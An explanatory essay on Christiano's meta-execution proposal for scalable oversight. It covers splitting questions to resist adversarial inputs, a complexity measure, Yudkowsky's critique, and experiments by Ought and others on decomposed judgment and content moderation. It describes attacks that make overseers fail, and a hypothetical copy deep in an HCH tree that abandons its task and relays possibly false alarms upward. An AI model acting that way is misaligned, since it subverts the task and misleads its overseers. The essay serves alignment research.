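Christiano mainly wants to protect the system from attacks, meaning inputs that reliably make a person stop cooperating. Because these inputs work reliably, extra copies of the person can't outvote the failure. In one of his examples, a person fails badly whenever they see the phrase "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows about this weakness. An attacker could send the phrase directly to an ordinary reviewer. Under meta-execution, the attacker would have to get the copies to put the phrase together themselves, which is harder because they choose their own wording and can vary it at random.

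### Why small parts might be safe

Christiano's argument that splitting helps depends on a measure of complexity. He imagines picking questions at random. Sometimes he would type random characters or ask about an event in his life. Half the time, he would take a random question and pick one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces question Q, the complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log µ(Q). With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits, so a question with a one-in-1,000 chance has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one with a one-in-a-million chance has about 20.

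Some questions are too simple to split further. Christiano hopes that even the simplest attack is more complex than these questions. If so, the copies can keep splitting a question until every part is simpler than the simplest attack, and therefore safe.

Splitting a question works only if each part is simpler than the original. Suppose every question has N parts. Half of the random picks are parts of other questions, so the chance of picking a particular part is at least Σµ(Qᵢ)/2N, where the sum covers all the questions that could produce it. The part is therefore simpler than the original question if the original makes up less than 1/(2N) of that sum. With 16 parts, the limit is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so each part has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the whole question, and a person who sees only that part should have less than a one-in-32 chance of guessing the whole.

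The question "Does event D mean death?" easily passes this test because it could come from countless reports, but "Did the guards send his mother the video?" probably fails because it reveals most of the story.

Christiano guesses that 100 million random questions contain no attack, which on this scale puts the simplest attack at about 27 bits or more. He would not feel safe with 10³⁰ questions, or about 100 bits. He is sure that his definition of complexity is not the right one and expects someone to find a better one.

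A bigger problem for reviewers is that this scale measures how rare a question is rather than how upsetting it is. "Is the child dead?" is short and common. If one random question in 1,000 describes a killing, it takes only about 10 bits of selection to find one. Christiano accepts a limit of this kind, writing that splitting probably couldn't help a person who failed whenever they saw a phrase as common as "one more". So his argument applies to people who cope with ordinary questions and fail on very unusual ones. Splitting would give little protection to a reviewer whose judgment gets slightly worse whenever a report mentions a dead child.

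### When the reaction can't be split

Some judgments, such as a panicked answer to the thought experiment about simulations and torture, cannot be split into steps. Christiano suggests several ways to make the system depend less on such a reaction.

The copies could answer many versions of the question, with the details varied. If the rating falls from 9 to 5 when a plain verb replaces a graphic one, the wording, rather than the event, must account for much of the rating. Mock jurors convicted more often after seeing gruesome photographs in color than in black and white, so this kind of comparison could catch a real effect. The comparison fails if the idea itself causes the panic, because every version contains the idea. It is also harder on human reviewers, since ten versions of a horrible report mean ten more readings of it.

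Another copy could consider the question in the abstract and look for reasons to distrust a gut reaction. It might be told only that item X is about how likely a frightening event is, and reply that fear often makes people overestimate such risks. But this requires someone to already know about the bias.

Christiano would also treat the reaction as one piece of evidence. Suppose copies react with horror to 90% of severe reports and 30% of mild ones. If half of all reports are severe, horror raises the probability that a report is severe from 50% to 75%. Now suppose the abstract check finds that the report uses lurid language, and that copies react with horror to 80% of mild reports written that way. The same reaction then raises the probability only to about 53%. The system would still count the horror as evidence, but it would need other evidence before giving a high rating.

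If a reaction survives all these checks, Christiano isn't sure we should call it a vulnerability. His doubt is reasonable for questions of value, since horror at torture may be the right response, but less convincing for questions of fact, because people can consistently overestimate a danger however someone describes it.

An alarmed copy could also affect the others. Critics of HCH imagine a copy deep in the tree who ignores the assigned task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If people tend to pass on alarming messages, that reply could reach the top whether or not it is true. Limiting replies to "yes", "no" or a number would stop most of the alarm from spreading, but a wrong "yes" would still get through.

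### Judgments that need the whole

People who speak French and English can usually translate a sentence without being able to say how. They learned from many examples, and can use what they learned only by reading and translating the sentence. If each copy sees one word, much of that skill is lost. Christiano, who credits the example to the researcher Wei Dai, would split the task anyway and accept a worse translation. He writes that after enough splitting, the system might be unable to translate French at all and only able to recommend a dictionary.

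He hopes a system built from such limited copies could still become very capable by learning to use outside information, including human expertise. Relying on outside information may be acceptable for translation, where the system can consult a dictionary, but there is no similar reference for the severity of every report.

A severity rating can sometimes be split into small questions. If a policy gives 9 points to any deliberate killing by an official, the rater needs only a few yes-or-no answers. In other cases, severity depends on how the details combine. "I know which school your daughter goes to" contains no violent word and could be friendly from a neighbor, but it is a threat from a stranger who has just lost an argument. A parser could preserve some of this by reporting that person A told person B about the location of B's child, but the rater would still have to think to ask whether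 the two had been arguing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a broader version of this problem in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that if good people each operate one small part of a machine and nobody understands what the whole machine does, their goodness doesn't carry over to the machine. A copy who would refuse to excuse a killing can't object if all it sees is "Is number A larger than number B?" Christiano replies that bad behavior in the whole system must come from some specific pressure toward it, which designers can try to avoid creating. He agrees that splitting can go wrong in this way, and proposes testing simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expect different results.

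When Christiano first proposed meta-execution as a protection against attacks, his biggest uncertainty was whether it could work at all. He later added a note conceding that it can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

### What happened when people split questions

The research organization Ought (2020) tested question-splitting on 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read each review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of short quotations, sometimes with smaller claims in between, and another expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

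| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Splitting the argument therefore let people who had never read the review do somewhat better than guessing. But these results are best cases, because Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' answers after seeing the data. Three other rules gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55% for the longer arguments. The choice of rule mattered so much because judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely.

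Even with the best rule, the system rejected 14 of 24 true claims. Some of those rejections came from a strict threshold, because Ought wanted to accept as few false claims as possible. The system's sensitivity was also limited. The figures in the last row give a d′ of about 1.5, but this estimate is imprecise because there was only one false acceptance.

Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the critic meant immature adults, and one of the characters had finished college. The evidence for this was scattered through the review, so the expert arguing against the claim couldn't fit it into a short quotation. Ought found similar trouble with irony, and with a paragraph that made a film sound good although no single sentence praised it. A report can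 also convey cruelty gradually, without stating it in any one sentence.

Judges also tended to overlook missing evidence. Ought took a closer look at nine false claims that had passed under one of the rules and found this problem in eight. That is worrying for severity ratings, because a missing fact, such as whether the victim consented, can completely change the answer.

The experiment is only a partial test of meta-execution. Judges read ordinary text rather than abstract references, and the material wasn't distressing. No comparable group of judges read the whole reviews, so we can't tell how much the splitting itself reduced accuracy.

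A 2018 experiment gave people more context but still had poor results. In it, 103 programmers volunteered to solve mathematical puzzles in relay, each working for ten minutes before handing over their notes and code. They could all read the original puzzle. In 48 hours of combined work, they solved four of the 40 puzzles they started. On one puzzle, a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 people, probably because nobody had enough time to find it. The programmers were new to this way of working, so they might have improved with practice.

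Small experiments can't rule out question-splitting, as its defenders point out, because the proposal relies on far larger trees and on methods that people would refine over time. This also means that nobody has yet shown the method working on anything as subtle as a veiled threat.

### Does a narrower question make an image less upsetting?

Splitting changes the question a person answers as well as the material they see. A reviewer might have to say whether a picture contains a uniform rather than whether it shows a war crime. McDonough and colleagues mention that guides for people who handle graphic images give similar advice, suggesting they focus on details such as clothing instead of faces.

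In *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026), Lewitzka et al. at Flinders University tested whether the type of decision people make about negative images matters. In the first two experiments, with 222 and 225 people, they randomly assigned one group to judge what the images showed and the other to judge their composition. If thinking about an image's meaning caused the harm, the composition group should have fared better.

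In the first experiment, the people who judged content had fewer intrusions than the composition group, and found them less unwanted and less emotionally intense. The second experiment found no differences, so the benefit may have been due to chance. In a third experiment, 221 people either judged content or just looked at the images. Those who just looked had a larger rise in negative mood, but the groups did not differ in anxiety or intrusions.

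Everyone in these experiments saw whole images, so the results don't show how seeing only a fragment would affect a reviewer. They do suggest that asking a narrow question about a horrible image won't make it easier to bear. If meta-execution protects people, it must do so by limiting what they see. Even that is uncertain, since the group's earlier work on blurring suggests that people may imagine what they can't see.

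The experiments were also short, and they measured feelings rather than accuracy. A question about composition might distract a reviewer from a detail that matters, or it might keep a shocking detail from influencing an unrelated answer.

Splitting reports into fragments doesn't necessarily reduce how much disturbing material each human reviewer sees. Suppose ten people handle 100 reports, each with three disturbing sentences. If everyone reads ten whole reports, each person sees 30 of those sentences. If a computer distributes the sentences evenly, each person still sees 30, but without the context that might explain them or show that the victim survived. HCH would avoid this buildup because each fresh copy could read one fragment and stop. A company with human staff could get a similar benefit only by hiring many more people or having a model read most of the fragments.
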